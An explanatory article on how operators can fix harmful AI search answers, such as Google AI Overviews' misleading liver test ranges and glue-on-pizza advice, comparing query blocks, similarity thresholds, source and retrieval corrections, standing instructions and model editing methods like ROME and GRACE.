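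A general check for factual errors can also miss specific harmful claims. GPT-4.1 passed 93.4% of the 861 overviews covered by HealthBench's general criterion. When the criteria also named a specific harmful claim, 28% of the overviews that had passed the general check contained one. The clinicians who reviewed Google's examples may have been more careful than GPT-4.1, but this result is a reason to ask reviewers about particular claims and warnings.

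An omission should count as an error when an ordinary reader would draw a false and harmful conclusion from the answer and a short addition would prevent it. The missing liver warning meets this standard if readers infer that a normal result means a healthy liver, but leaving out how a laboratory measures liver enzymes does not. Researchers could test whether the missing warning misleads readers by showing one group the original answer and another group the same answer with the warning added, then asking both whether someone with normal results should still go to a follow-up appointment. If both groups gave the same advice, the Trust's objection would be much weaker.

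Checking grounding will not reveal an omission of this kind, because the check starts from sentences already in the answer. Xu and colleagues use the label "omitted" for the opposite problem, a claim in the answer that is missing from the cited pages. To find out why a warning is absent, an operator has to look for it in the pages the model received. If it is there, the model dropped it while summarising. If none of the pages contains it, the operator can add a page that does and run the search again.

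### From one clean search to the whole error

After a removal, it is tempting to reason that the reported search is clean and so the error is gone. This conclusion needs help from three premises:

1. The fix acted on the cause of the harmful claim.
2. The rewordings share that cause.
3. The searches that someone tested represent the scope of the error.

If the fix removed a cause shared by every search in the scope, the error is gone and further tests will only confirm this. If the tested searches represent the whole scope and none of them shows the error, it has at least become rare, whatever caused it. A single clean result for the reported search does not establish that the error is gone or rare across the scope.

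A fix can remove the claim from the reported search without removing its cause. A block, for example, leaves the page, the model and the instructions unchanged, so the claim can still appear in any search that gets past the block. The operator can check whether the cause remains by running the reported search on an internal copy of the system with the block lifted. A correction can also miss the cause. If the operator corrects a web page but the model retains the same wrong figure, the reported search may look clean for a few runs and then return the claim again.

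Different wordings of a question can also produce the same false claim for different reasons. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 wordings return the male liver figures. For 60 of them, the figures come from one American page. For the other 40, the search finds no page with a range, so the model answers from stored knowledge. Correcting the page would fix the reported search and the 59 others that relied on it. The remaining 40 would still return the wrong figures, even though the operator had correctly fixed a real cause. Short searches and abbreviations are likely to be among the 40, because they can return different pages than a full question does.

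Even a tester who tries many searches can be misled by which ones they choose. In the spring audit, 64.7% of searches phrased as questions produced an overview, compared with 9.5% of all others. The rate was 60.6% for searches that began with "what", as both of the withdrawn liver searches did, and 12.6% for three-word searches that were not questions, such as "lft reference range". A tester who turns a reported question into keywords may therefore find no overview and credit the fix, even though an overview was unlikely to appear anyway.

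These rates compare different searches, not rewordings of the same one. More than half of the searches in the audit were about sport, and a short trending search may be just a name. The gap between a health question and its keyword version could be much smaller, and "lft reference range" produced an overview on 11 January. But length also had an effect, since even among searches that were not questions, the rate rose to 38.7% for those of six words or more.

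The reported searches are a skewed sample. The answers Google withdrew were for complete, correctly spelled questions, the kind a journalist or charity is likely to type when checking a health answer. A patient with a printout from the surgery may copy the abbreviation at the top of the page, and is less likely to know that the answer is wrong or to report it. If the tester's rewordings resemble the reported questions, the tests will also miss the searches these patients make.

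## Blocking an answer by query, topic or feature

An operator can block a harmful answer without knowing what causes it, by using a rule that withholds AI answers for certain searches. Whether the block still works when someone rewords the question depends on how the rule identifies those searches.

### From one exact text to a whole subject

The narrowest rule blocks an AI answer only when the search matches a listed query character for character. If the list contains "what is the normal range for liver blood tests", a user who adds a question mark can still get an AI answer.

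A program can avoid such accidents by normalising the text before comparing it. It can ignore capitals, punctuation and word order, cut "tests" to "test", and drop common words such as "what" and "the". "Liver blood test normal range" then matches the reported search, because both reduce to blood, liver, normal, range and test. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, used similar steps to remove near-duplicates from a collection of real searches. But "lft reference range" reduces to different words, so it isn't blocked unless someone has programmed it to be treated as a search about liver blood tests.

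Matching by meaning is meant to catch such cases without a list of synonyms. An encoder, usually a small language model, turns each text into a long list of numbers, and its developers train it to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists:

s(q, r) = E(q) · E(r) / (|E(q)| |E(r)|)

E(q) is the encoder's list for the new search q, and E(r) is its list for a reported search r. Identical texts score 1. The rule blocks q if s(q, r) reaches a chosen threshold for any reported search, so a lower threshold blocks more searches.

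An operator can also train a topic classifier on searches that people have labelled as about liver results or not. With suitable examples, the classifier can learn that "my liver results are all normal, can I skip my appointment" belongs to the topic, even though its wording is very different from the reported search. It may still miss abbreviations and misspellings that its examples did not include.

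The widest block switches the feature off for a whole subject, as the UK charities wanted when they asked Google to suspend AI summaries on health. Rewording a question then rarely brings the error back, provided that the system identifies the subject correctly. That can be hard with a query like "alt 45", which could refer to a liver enzyme or a keyboard shortcut. The block also removes every sound answer on the subject, and Google was showing overviews for 96.4% of the health questions in the September 2026 audit.

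Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reported on 12 January that Google had removed summaries only for the phrases people had flagged. Google could have used an exact list, a normalised list or a high similarity threshold to do this. According to the article, Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust had noted that "lft reference range" still brought up the same incorrect summaries. Her remarks in The Independent don't include that wording, so they don't establish that the remaining overviews repeated the old text.

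### Eight searches at two thresholds

The table applies matching by meaning to the four liver searches from January and to four neighbouring questions. The similarity scores are made up, and the example assumes that the system answers all four neighbouring questions soundly.

| Search | Score against the reported search | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| what is the normal range for liver blood tests (reported) | 1.00 | blocked | blocked |
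| what is the normal range for liver function tests | 0.95 | blocked | blocked |
| lft test reference range | 0.78 | missed | blocked |
| lft reference range | 0.72 | missed | blocked |
| how long do liver blood tests take | 0.83 | left alone | overblocked |
| what is the normal range for blood pressure | 0.80 | left alone | overblocked |
| do I need to fast before a liver blood test | 0.75 | left alone | overblocked |
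| is an ALT of 450 normal | 0.55 | left alone | left alone |

At a threshold of 0.90, the block misses two of the three rewordings and withholds no sound answers. At 0.70, it catches every rewording but also withholds three of the four sound answers. No threshold in between gets everything right, because the question about how long the tests take, which has a sound answer, scores higher than the rewording "lft reference range". Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, state the general rule that if a wrong match scores at least as high as a right one, every threshold that accepts the right one also accepts the wrong one.

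The choice between the two thresholds therefore depends on how much harm each mistake does. If people type all eight searches equally often, the lower threshold removes two more harmful answers and three more sound ones. That is worth doing if showing a harmful answer does more than one and a half times as much damage as losing a sound one. Most people would accept that exchange for a claim that could keep an ill person away from a doctor. An operator should also weight each search by how often people make it, though outsiders usually don't know those frequencies.

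An operator would least want to lose a good answer about an ALT of 450, because it sends the reader to a doctor. But "is an ALT of 45 normal" may produce the original error, and an encoder would probably score it almost the same as the question about 450. A threshold low enough to block one would probably block both.

Adding known rewordings to the list works better here than lowering the threshold. If the operator adds "lft reference range", the longer "lft" search might score 0.97 against the new entry, and a threshold of 0.90 would then block all four liver searches and none of the neighbours. This helps only with wordings similar to those somebody has thought of, so an operator would want to collect many rewordings before setting up the block, rather than rely on a newspaper's two extra examples.

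### Measured errors in matching by meaning

The nearest measurements come from semantic caches, which save money by storing a language model's answers and reusing them when a new query is similar enough to an old one. Like a block, a cache has to determine whether two people are asking the same thing.

Matching mistakes have different consequences in a cache and a block, however. If a cache wrongly matches two queries, the user gets an answer to somebody else's question. If a block does, the user loses the AI answer but still sees the ordinary search results. A missed match in a cache uses a little extra computing time, whereas one in a block leaves a harmful answer on the page. Thresholds that suit a cache are therefore likely to be too high for a block.

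Cheema, Aamir and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off in *TweakLLM*, using pairs of Quora questions that people had labelled as duplicates or not. With a threshold of 0.70, about 10% of the matches were wrong. Raising it to 0.97 cut this to about 3%, but the cache then matched only about a fifth of the true duplicates. A block with that match rate would leave the harmful answer in place for about four in five rewordings.

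Search queries are shorter than Quora questions and often aren't sentences. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, took 120,000 test queries from a web search log. "Best workout plan for weight loss" and "best workout routine to lose weight" had a similarity score of 0.89, while "credit card for very bad credit" and "credit cards for horrible credit" scored 0.93. Human reviewers accepted both matches, but a threshold of 0.97 would have rejected them. Cui and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate their method, so they don't show how common such scores are.

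High thresholds did not reliably prevent wrong matches either. Cui and colleagues ran 15 tests, combining five collections of queries with three limits on the share of queries that could receive a wrong answer (0.5%, 1% and 2%). Wrong answers exceeded the limit in six tests at a fixed threshold of 0.97, six at 0.98 and five at 0.99.

Their own cache, Surplus, adjusts how readily it accepts a match as it learns which earlier matches were right. It stayed within the limit on wrong matches in all 15 tests, but under the 1% limit it left most reworded searches unmatched. It reused a stored answer for only 6.9% of search queries, although a correct one was available for 57% of five-word queries and 76% of those with eight or more words. Doubling the limit to 2% raised reuse to 11.9%.

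An encoder can miss that two differently worded texts mean the same thing, or treat similarly worded texts as close in meaning when they aren't. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) gives a similarity of about 0.65 for "Check NVDA price" and "What's NVDA trading at?", which ask for the same share price, while "check email" and "send email" are near neighbours. "Lft reference range" resembles the first case, since an encoder must be able to interpret the abbreviation to place the search near the full question.

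*Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) describes a test on deliberately difficult queries, of which 54 were true rewordings and 146 needed a different answer, for instance because they named another region or reversed the meaning. At the chosen threshold, similarity alone would have accepted all 146 wrong matches and missed 7 of the rewordings. The designers wrote the starting questions by hand to test their own system, so ordinary searches would probably give a less extreme result.

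That system avoided all 146 wrong matches by also checking whether the queries agreed on details such as the measure, the region and the purpose. A search operator could similarly block a search only if it resembles a reported one and also asks for a range or a judgement on a result. The question about fasting would then keep its answer. But the extra check has to cover the right details. In *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines* (2026), queries about different sensors or periods could score above 0.95 for similarity and also pass a second, stricter model that judged the match.

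Operators can't rely on an encoder's reputation without testing it at the threshold they intend to use, because a model can rank pairs well and still have no threshold at which a useful share of its matches is right. Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, compared nine encoders and ten reranking models, which re-score the encoder's candidates, on 74,265 labelled pairs. One reranker scored 0.816 for ranking true matches above false ones, but only 0.290 on a measure of how precise a cache stays as it answers more queries, where the highest possible score was 0.809. The encoders alone averaged 0.383 on that measure.

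### A gate that still worked on reworded questions

A more encouraging result comes from unlearning, the attempt to stop a trained model from producing certain knowledge. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) put a similarity gate in front of a model. They sorted the material to be suppressed into clusters. When a question arrives, an encoder compares it with the centre of each cluster. If any similarity score reaches 0.55, the gate opens and the program shifts the model's internal calculations away from the unwanted material. Otherwise, the model answers as usual.

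The method was tested on a model that had learned facts about fictional authors. In one test, the gate opened for 86% of questions about the authors the model was supposed to forget and for 1% of unrelated inputs. When the questions were surrounded by text meant to trick the model, the gate opened for only 74% of them.

Turani and colleagues measured how much the model still remembered, how useful it remained and how fluently it wrote when questions were reworded. The results matched those for the original wordings at every strength of the intervention. This is good evidence that the gate coped with rewording, but they do not report how often it opened for the reworded questions. If it performed equally well on them, it would also miss a similar share, and it missed about one original question in seven in the test with the 86% rate.

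The gate's task was easier than narrowly blocking liver searches. It only had to recognise questions about certain authors, and counting shared words worked as well as the encoder. Some questions about other fictional authors, whom the model was supposed to remember, also scored above 0.55. A gate of this kind could probably separate liver tests from cookery, but it would have more trouble telling a question about normal ranges from one about how long the results take.

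Turani and colleagues also tested a simpler version in which the same gate added an instruction to refuse. On a scale where higher means more forgotten, the smallest Llama model they tested scored 0.07 before any intervention, 0.13 with the refusal and 0.68 with their own method. A refusal hides the answer from the user but leaves the model almost as likely to produce it if the instruction is removed. Their method doesn't delete the material either, and anyone who removes the gate's stored data gets the original model back.

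### Other routes to the same claim

A block on AI Overviews doesn't cover AI Mode, which the results page still offered after the liver overviews had disappeared. If AI Mode gives the same wrong answer, readers can still reach it with one click, and the operator needs a separate block there.

A block can also miss the same question in another language. A list of English texts will not match "Welche Leberwerte sind normal?", and an encoder trained mainly on English may place it far from the reported search. The German answer may not contain the error, though, since Chen and Chen's shopping queries often brought up different websites when translated. An operator therefore has to check for both the block and the error in each language.

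Removing an overview can also leave the reader with a featured snippet, a passage that Google extracts from a web page and displays as a direct answer. Hu and colleagues examined 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy. Overviews appeared for 84% of them, snippets for 33%, and both for 22%. About a quarter of the searches with an overview therefore also had a snippet, compared with roughly two thirds of those without an overview. The two groups of searches may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that a snippet may take the place of a blocked overview. Google showed short excerpts from ordinary results for the two liver searches whose overviews were withdrawn.

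When an overview and a snippet appeared together, they gave inconsistent information in 33% of cases, or 41% when Hu and colleagues compared the highlighted parts. A snippet may therefore correct the overview's mistake or introduce one of its own, and the inconsistency rate alone doesn't show which is more common.

A snippet that replaces a blocked overview is even less likely to supply a missing warning. Only 11% of the overviews and 7% of the snippets contained medical safeguards. Hu and colleagues had people judge this by hand, which makes the figures more trustworthy than a language model's ratings would be, but the audit covered only two health topics. If an overview about liver tests lacks the warning about normal results, a snippet from a page of test ranges may leave the reader with the same false impression.

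### Blocking first and repairing later

Finding the cause of an error can take much longer than adding a search to a blocklist. The argument for blocking first is that people should not keep reading a dangerous answer while the operator investigates. This argument assumes that blocking is quick, that whatever appears instead is safer, that the block protects enough of the people at risk, and that the operator will still fix the error.

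Speed is the easiest of these to accept, but the liver searches show that a quick tool can go unused. The British Liver Trust had identified the problem about a year before Google withdrew the overviews, so faster blocking would have made little difference.

Whether ordinary links are safer than the overview they replace depends on the error. If an overview tells people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, taking it down removes a false instruction, and most readers are probably better off with the links. The benefit is less certain when the overview omits a warning, because the linked pages may omit it too.

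How many patients a block protects depends on how they search. Even a list of exact queries protects most patients if most of them type one of the two questions whose answers were withdrawn, but it protects very few if they mostly copy "LFT" from a printout. Google could check this in its search logs and decide how broadly to block.

The weakest assumption is that a repair will follow the block. Once the answer people complained about is gone, journalists who repeat the reported search find nothing wrong, and the team responsible, which has other work to do, is under less pressure to fix the error. An operator can guard against this by giving every block an end date, so that someone has to decide whether the error is fixed before the answer returns.

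Removals can also mislead the public. Someone who reads that Google has removed misleading liver summaries, and then gets an overview for "lft reference range", may trust it more than before. This effect is plausible but unproven. A notice that Google had withheld an AI answer for safety reasons would at least show users that the answer had been blocked rather than corrected, but Google does not comment on individual removals.

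The main objection to blocking a whole subject is that it also removes sound answers. In the September 2026 audit, about 22% of the overviews checked for a specific harmful claim contained one. Switching off health overviews would also have removed the other 78%. The loss is smaller than that percentage suggests, because many of those overviews had different faults and users would still have had the ordinary search results. Even so, a long block would be hard to justify for an error confined to liver tests.

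Blocking first is easiest to defend when the claim is dangerous and the block covers the known rewordings as well as the reported search. In that case, it is reasonable to lose a few answers about fasting or waiting times for some weeks. During those weeks, a repair can be tested only on an internal copy with the block lifted.

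## Correcting the sources, the retrieval or the instructions

An operator can often repair a harmful answer without altering the language model, by changing the text the model is given before it answers. The operator can correct or demote a web page, change how the search engine chooses pages, give the model a verified statement, or add an instruction to every search. How well a repair works for reworded searches depends on which of these steps it changes.

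### Which searches each repair should reach

Correcting a page should help every search that fetches the page and takes the harmful claim from it, however the user words the question, but not searches that get the claim elsewhere. The operator rarely owns the page, so it usually has to persuade the publisher to correct it. The publisher could also withdraw the page from overviews, but Xu and colleagues note that in spring 2026 the settings for this also affected ordinary search results.

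The operator can demote a page in the ranking without asking anyone, so that the model is less likely to receive it. This helps if a sound page takes its place. A common question about liver tests probably matches plenty of good British pages, but an unusual wording may match only a few, and the next one down may contain the same ranges for men.

Some changes to retrieval cover a whole class of searches. An operator could prefer British health pages for users in Britain. This should help with any wording that the system recognises as a health question but, like a topic block, could miss "alt 45". The operator could also expand "lft" to "liver function test" before searching, so that "lft reference range" brings up much the same pages as the full question. That wouldn't help someone who types "are my liver numbers ok". *QE-RAG* (2025), a test of retrieval systems with mistyped queries, found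 that correcting spelling before the search reduced the loss of accuracy, as did training the retrieval step on mistyped queries.

A verified statement is a short text that the operator has checked, such as "some people with serious liver disease have normal liver blood tests". The software adds it to the pages the model reads. The software must still identify which searches need the statement, so it can make the same matching mistakes as it would with a block, but an unnecessary match does less damage. If it adds the liver statement to a search about blood pressure, the model can leave the statement out of its answer, whereas a block would remove the whole answer. The operator can therefore match more loosely and catch more rewordings.

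An operator could give the model a standing instruction never to state a range for a blood test without saying whom it applies to and that a normal result doesn't rule out disease. The instruction applies to what the model is about to write, so it doesn't have to match the wording of the search and should work for "lft reference range", for the woman of 70 and for the German search. But it works only when the model follows it, and an instruction given to AI Overviews doesn't automatically apply in AI Mode.

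Adding the reported search to the instruction as an example could narrow the instruction's effect. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery*, describe a search system for geographic data in which a small model wrote database queries. The model was unreliable without examples, but it followed their form too closely when the prompt included them.

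### Glue on pizza

In May 2024, an AI Overview suggested adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. The news site 404 Media, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google's A.I. Answers Said to Put Glue in Pizza*, traced the advice to a Reddit post from 11 years earlier. Google likewise said that some overviews had drawn on sarcastic or trolling posts in discussion forums.

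Google announced more than a dozen technical improvements and described several of them. Some corrected the choice of sources by limiting the use of satire and humour, and of user-generated content in answers that could give misleading advice. Others blocked overviews for certain classes of searches. Google got better at detecting nonsensical searches that shouldn't produce an overview, and restricted overviews for searches where they had been less helpful.

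In June 2024, Google's AI overviews again recommended adding glue to pizza. According to 9to5Google, Google had stopped showing overviews for the searches that first produced this advice, but a developer, Colin McMillen, found that "how much glue to add to pizza" still brought one up. The Verge got the same result, and a featured snippet also used the information. Fortune (2024) reported that the overview now cited a Business Insider article about the fiasco. Android Authority's *Google's AI eats its own words, recommends adding glue to pizza again* (2024) appeared on 12 June. When 9to5Google tried the search, the overview was gone.

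McMillen's search for how much glue to add to pizza was not strictly a rewording of the search about cheese sliding off, because it assumed that glue belongs on pizza. But both searches produced the same bad advice, so both were within the scope of the error.

Google's limit on user-generated content may have worked as intended, because the new source was a news article. Deleting the Reddit post would not have affected that article either. The same could happen with a medical error, because a newspaper that quotes a harmful answer to criticise it creates another page containing the claim. In January 2026, the Guardian's article was the top result for several liver searches.

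Google may also have reduced the number of bad answers in 2024 by showing fewer overviews. BrightEdge, a content marketing platform, found that the share of searches with an overview had gradually fallen from 84% to 15%. Google disputed these figures and told Fortune that BrightEdge's searches were not representative.

Two years later, Xu and colleagues found that 14.2% of the pages cited in overviews came from platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, compared with 49.9% of the links on the first page of results. For health searches the shares were 10.7% and 26.7%. Reddit alone accounted for 0.87% of citations. This is consistent with Google still limiting user-generated content, but the audit has no measurements from before the 2024 changes, so it can't show that they caused the difference. The share of citations is also only a rough guide to safety, because a hospital's YouTube video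 counts as user-generated in this audit and the Business Insider article would not.

### How a corrected page can fail to help

Suppose a publisher has corrected its page on liver tests and added the missing warning. The reported search now returns a sound answer, but a patient who types "lft reference range" still gets the old answer. The correction could have failed to reach that answer at several points.

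The model may not have searched at all. Some systems save time by skipping the search when the model seems able to answer from stored knowledge. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, tested such systems on 600 questions, each of which people had reworded in two ways. For one model, rewording changed the decision whether to search in up to 55% of cases. Overviews probably have this problem less often, since every overview in the spring audit cited at least one page. But a citation doesn't prove that the model relied on the page, and some overviews in the September audit cited no pages.

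If the system does search, the corrected page may rank too low. Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Style*, sampled 5,000 questions from each of four collections and had a language model make them less formal, harder to read or more polite. They also added typing errors, or translated questions into Afrikaans and back. They measured how well the first five passages from each of two retrieval programs covered the right answer. On average the score fell by about 15%. The largest fall was 40%, from 0.25 to roughly 0.15, when one program received less formal versions of real Bing searches.

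Some of this loss comes from errors in the altered questions rather than from the rewording itself. One translated question asks about "HMS Blankey" instead of HMS Blankney, and the misspelling makes the right page harder to find. But when annotators checked 250 of the altered questions, about 95% still had the same answer as the original.

When a question was altered, the right passages often ranked lower but stayed on the list. Typing errors reduced one program's score by 22% when Cao and colleagues counted the first five passages, but by only 12% when they counted the first 100. An operator can recover some of these passages by fetching more and using a second program to rerank them. In one test, this raised the retrieval score by 17% for altered questions and 7% for the originals. Answer accuracy rose by 8.5% for altered questions and 1.8% for the originals, though altered questions still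 did worse.

Other repairs to retrieval can make it worse for the original question. Cao and colleagues also tried a method in which a language model drafts a hypothetical answer and the system searches for pages similar to the draft. This improved retrieval by 2.6% for most types of altered question, but worsened it by 5.4% for the original questions and by 11% for the translated ones.

Even when the corrected page ranks high enough, the warning may not reach the model. Systems usually split pages into pieces, and *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that splitting and filtering can remove the text with the answer before the search begins. Systems also limit how much of each document the model reads. The limit was 100 words in one experiment in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation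 at the Query Level* (Perçin, Su and colleagues, 2025), so a warning at the foot of a long page would not have fitted. Putting the warning in the same sentence as the range would be safer.

Finally, the model can leave out the warning even when the retrieved page includes it, or add a figure that the page doesn't contain. Better sources alone may therefore not be enough, as Xu and colleagues also argued.

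### Separating retrieval from writing

An operator can find out which step is responsible by giving the model the same documents for every rewording. Any remaining differences in the answers must come from the writing step. Researchers at the bank Capital One and the University of Maryland did this in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025). They used a language model to reword questions from six collections, fetched five Wikipedia passages for each version, and used a small Llama model to write the answers with randomness switched off.

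Two rewordings of the same question had an average Jaccard score of 27% to 52% for their passages, depending on the collection. With five passages each, that means they shared roughly two or three. Another language model judged how far the answers agreed, with these results:

| Collection | Agreement, each wording with its own passages | Agreement, same passages for all wordings |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8% | 88.5% |
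| HotpotQA | 62.5% | 71.9% |
| 2Wiki | 65.5% | 76.4% |
| MuSiQue | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| ELI5 | 62.8% | 74.2% |
| Natural Questions | 53.2% | 68.2% |

Giving the model the same passages for every rewording removed between a quarter and a half of the disagreement between answers. The rest came from the model, which answered differently from the same passages when the wording changed. So in this system, a retrieval fix that led every rewording to the same corrected page would still have left at least half of the disagreement. Some of that disagreement is harmless, because two different answers can both be correct. A larger model might also vary less.

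Perçin and colleagues found that whether retrieval or the language model is the weaker step depends on the subject. They made questions more formal, vaguer or wordier, or added typing errors, then tested them on twelve combinations of retrieval methods and small language models. On questions from real Google searches, accuracy mostly rose and fell with retrieval quality. On biomedical questions, some combinations lost a lot of accuracy on vague or wordy versions even though retrieval quality hardly changed.

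They also measured how closely changes in the final answers followed changes in each step. In one combination, for the wordy biomedical questions, the correlation was 0.05 with retrieval and 0.35 with the model's performance when it received only correct documents. For wordy versions of the Google questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.11. These correlations are weak, and a vaguer question isn't a perfect rewording, but they are still a reason to check the writing step when repairing a medical answer, even if the search retrieves the right page every time.

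### When the correction contradicts the model

A supplied correction is most needed when the model would give the wrong answer from stored knowledge, which is also when the correction conflicts with that knowledge. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning and Li, 2026) cites several studies of this conflict, including DisentQA, which separates the answer based on the supplied text from the one based on stored knowledge.

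Supplying documents can remove an error for some wordings and leave it for others. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) compared questions that a model got wrong under every wording with questions whose answers depended on the wording. When the model also received retrieved documents, many questions moved from the first group to the second, and a smaller number moved the other way. Rewording was also more likely to change which documents were retrieved when a question's answers were unstable.

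This result makes a fix harder to check. Before the model received the documents, one failed search was a good sign that other wordings would fail too. Afterwards, the reported search might no longer return the error even though several rewordings still did. The documents were ordinary search results, not verified corrections, so some may not have contained the right answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a model answers wrongly despite receiving a correction.

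Perçin and colleagues tested that question more directly by supplying only correct documents. Light typing errors had badly affected the models' answers from stored knowledge, but they had little effect when the models had these documents. Making questions vague still reduced accuracy, and making biomedical questions wordy reduced it drastically. The experiment did not check whether the wrong answers came from stored knowledge.

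The wording of the prompt could also affect which source the model follows. Ning and Li told the model to use its own knowledge as well as the supplied evidence, and warned it that the evidence might be incomplete, irrelevant or untrusted. This warning is sensible when the evidence could include a joke, but it also gives the model a reason to disregard a true correction.

An operator could label its verified statement as checked by clinicians and tell the model to prefer it to everything else. To test this, the operator could supply the statement with every rewording it has collected and count how many answers still contain the harmful claim. Because the statement is always present, this tests the writing step separately from retrieval. However, any mistake or outdated guideline in the statement would appear in every answer that uses it. If the harmful claim persists despite the statement,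 the operator may have to change the model itself.

### Effects on neighbouring answers

Changing the sources can alter answers that nobody meant to change. Ning and Li expanded a system's sources from one part of a web collection to seven, keeping the model, the prompt and the number of documents per question the same. The system answered 400 questions twice before the change and twice after it. For 40 of them, it gave one answer both times before the change and a different answer both times after it.

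Overall accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points, so someone watching the average would have missed most of these changes. In one case the name of a ship changed from "The Devastator" to "The Executor", a plausible answer but a different ship. In another, the system had given no answer about an actress in the series *Line of Duty* and now named the right one. Adding six more parts of a web collection is a far bigger change than correcting one page, and is more like changing how Google ranks sources for all health searches.

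A standing instruction can have even wider effects, because the model receives it with every search. During the second round of glue stories, BGR suggested teaching the AI never to recommend non-edible substances in recipes, whatever it reads online. That rule would cover far more wordings than blocking the reported searches, but if the model applied it literally, it might also stop recommending baking paper or wooden skewers. An instruction that mentioned only glue would avoid this problem, but it would not stop the model from repeating a joke about another household product.

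The liver instruction has the same problem. If it covers all blood tests, it will change answers about cholesterol, iron and thyroid hormones. Some of these answers would improve, since many normal ranges depend on age, sex or laboratory, but every answer would get longer. In an answer about an ALT of 450, a sentence about people who are ill despite normal results would distract from the advice to see a doctor.

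The operator could limit the instruction to liver tests and require the warning only when a result is within the range. The model would then have to work out from "lft normal result" or "alt 45" that the instruction applies. If it didn't, the patient would get the old answer without the warning.

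## Editing or deleting knowledge inside the model

If a model keeps making a harmful claim even when the operator supplies a correct page, the claim probably comes from the model's stored knowledge. The operator could train a new model on better text, but this is expensive. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) puts the cost of training LLaMA, an early Meta model, at more than $2.4 million. Knowledge editing, which changes a trained model so that it states a different fact, is cheaper. Unlearning aims to remove the old claim without necessarily teaching a replacement.

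Editing and deleting knowledge both seem promising for reworded searches, because every wording that reaches the model passes through the same weights, the numbers it learned in training. But different wordings can use those weights differently, so correcting the answer to one question may leave the answer to a reworded version unchanged.

### Overwriting one fact with ROME

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and updates the list in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by matrices of weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the layers where GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts.

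Researchers gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is "Seattle". They then scrambled the numbers that represent the subject's name ("The Space Needle") and restored the model's original numbers one place at a time to see where this brought the answer back. Over 1,000 statements, scrambling lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the numbers at a single place, layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered an average of 8.7 percentage points.

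Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle layers work somewhat like a lookup table, in which the subject is the key and the facts about it are the value. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one matrix so that the subject's key leads to a new value:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

- W is the original matrix and Ŵ is the edited one.
- k\* is the key, the list of numbers that represents the subject at this layer.
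- v\* is the new value, the output that leads the model to the new answer.
- C describes what keys usually look like. Meng and colleagues estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
- Λ is the difference between the wanted output and the present one, scaled to the right size.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.

The change is "rank one" because it is a single column multiplied by a single row. If the edited matrix receives the key k\*, it gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the formula works out as:

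Ŵk = Wk + a(k)(v\* − Wk\*), where a(k) = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

a(k) is the share of the correction that a key k receives. It equals 1 for the edited key and should be close to 0 for an unrelated subject. A rewording whose key has a(k) = 0.6 gets 60% of the correction at this layer, which may or may not change the answer.

To keep the edit from depending on one exact wording, ROME averages the key over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name and searches for a value that produces the new answer after various opening words. It is also designed to leave the model's general description of the subject unchanged.

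The method should therefore cope with rewordings that keep the subject's name. "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" should have similar keys. The method is more likely to fail if the name changes. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an edited model that answers correctly about "the president of the U.S." but not about "the U.S. leader". An edit made with the words "liver blood tests" could fail on "lft reference range" for the same reason.

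ROME is also a poor fit for the liver error. Each edit specifies a subject, a relation and one new object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in" and "Paris". An operator could write "the upper limit for ALT is 40" in this form, but the statement would be wrong for a laboratory with a different limit. The missing warning that ill people can have normal results is even harder to express as a single object.

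### Storing corrections beside the model with GRACE

GRACE, the method developed by Hartvigsen and colleagues, leaves the weights alone and adds a list of corrections to one layer. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the model's internal state, recorded just before that layer when the model made the mistake. The value is a replacement state that leads to the right answer. When a new question arrives, the program finds the nearest recorded key kᵢ and applies this rule:

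- if d(h, kᵢ) < εᵢ, use the stored value vᵢ
- otherwise, let the model calculate as usual

Here h is the internal state for the new question, d is the straight-line distance between two states, and εᵢ is the radius for that entry. ROME can apply part of a correction to a reworded question, but GRACE applies either all of it or none.

Suppose an operator stores a correction for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" with a radius of 1 (the distances here are invented). The same question with "liver function tests" might lie 0.8 away and get the correction, while "lft reference range" might lie 4 away and get the old answer. A radius of 5 would include both, but perhaps also the question about how long the tests take. The operator faces the same choice when setting a similarity threshold for blocking.

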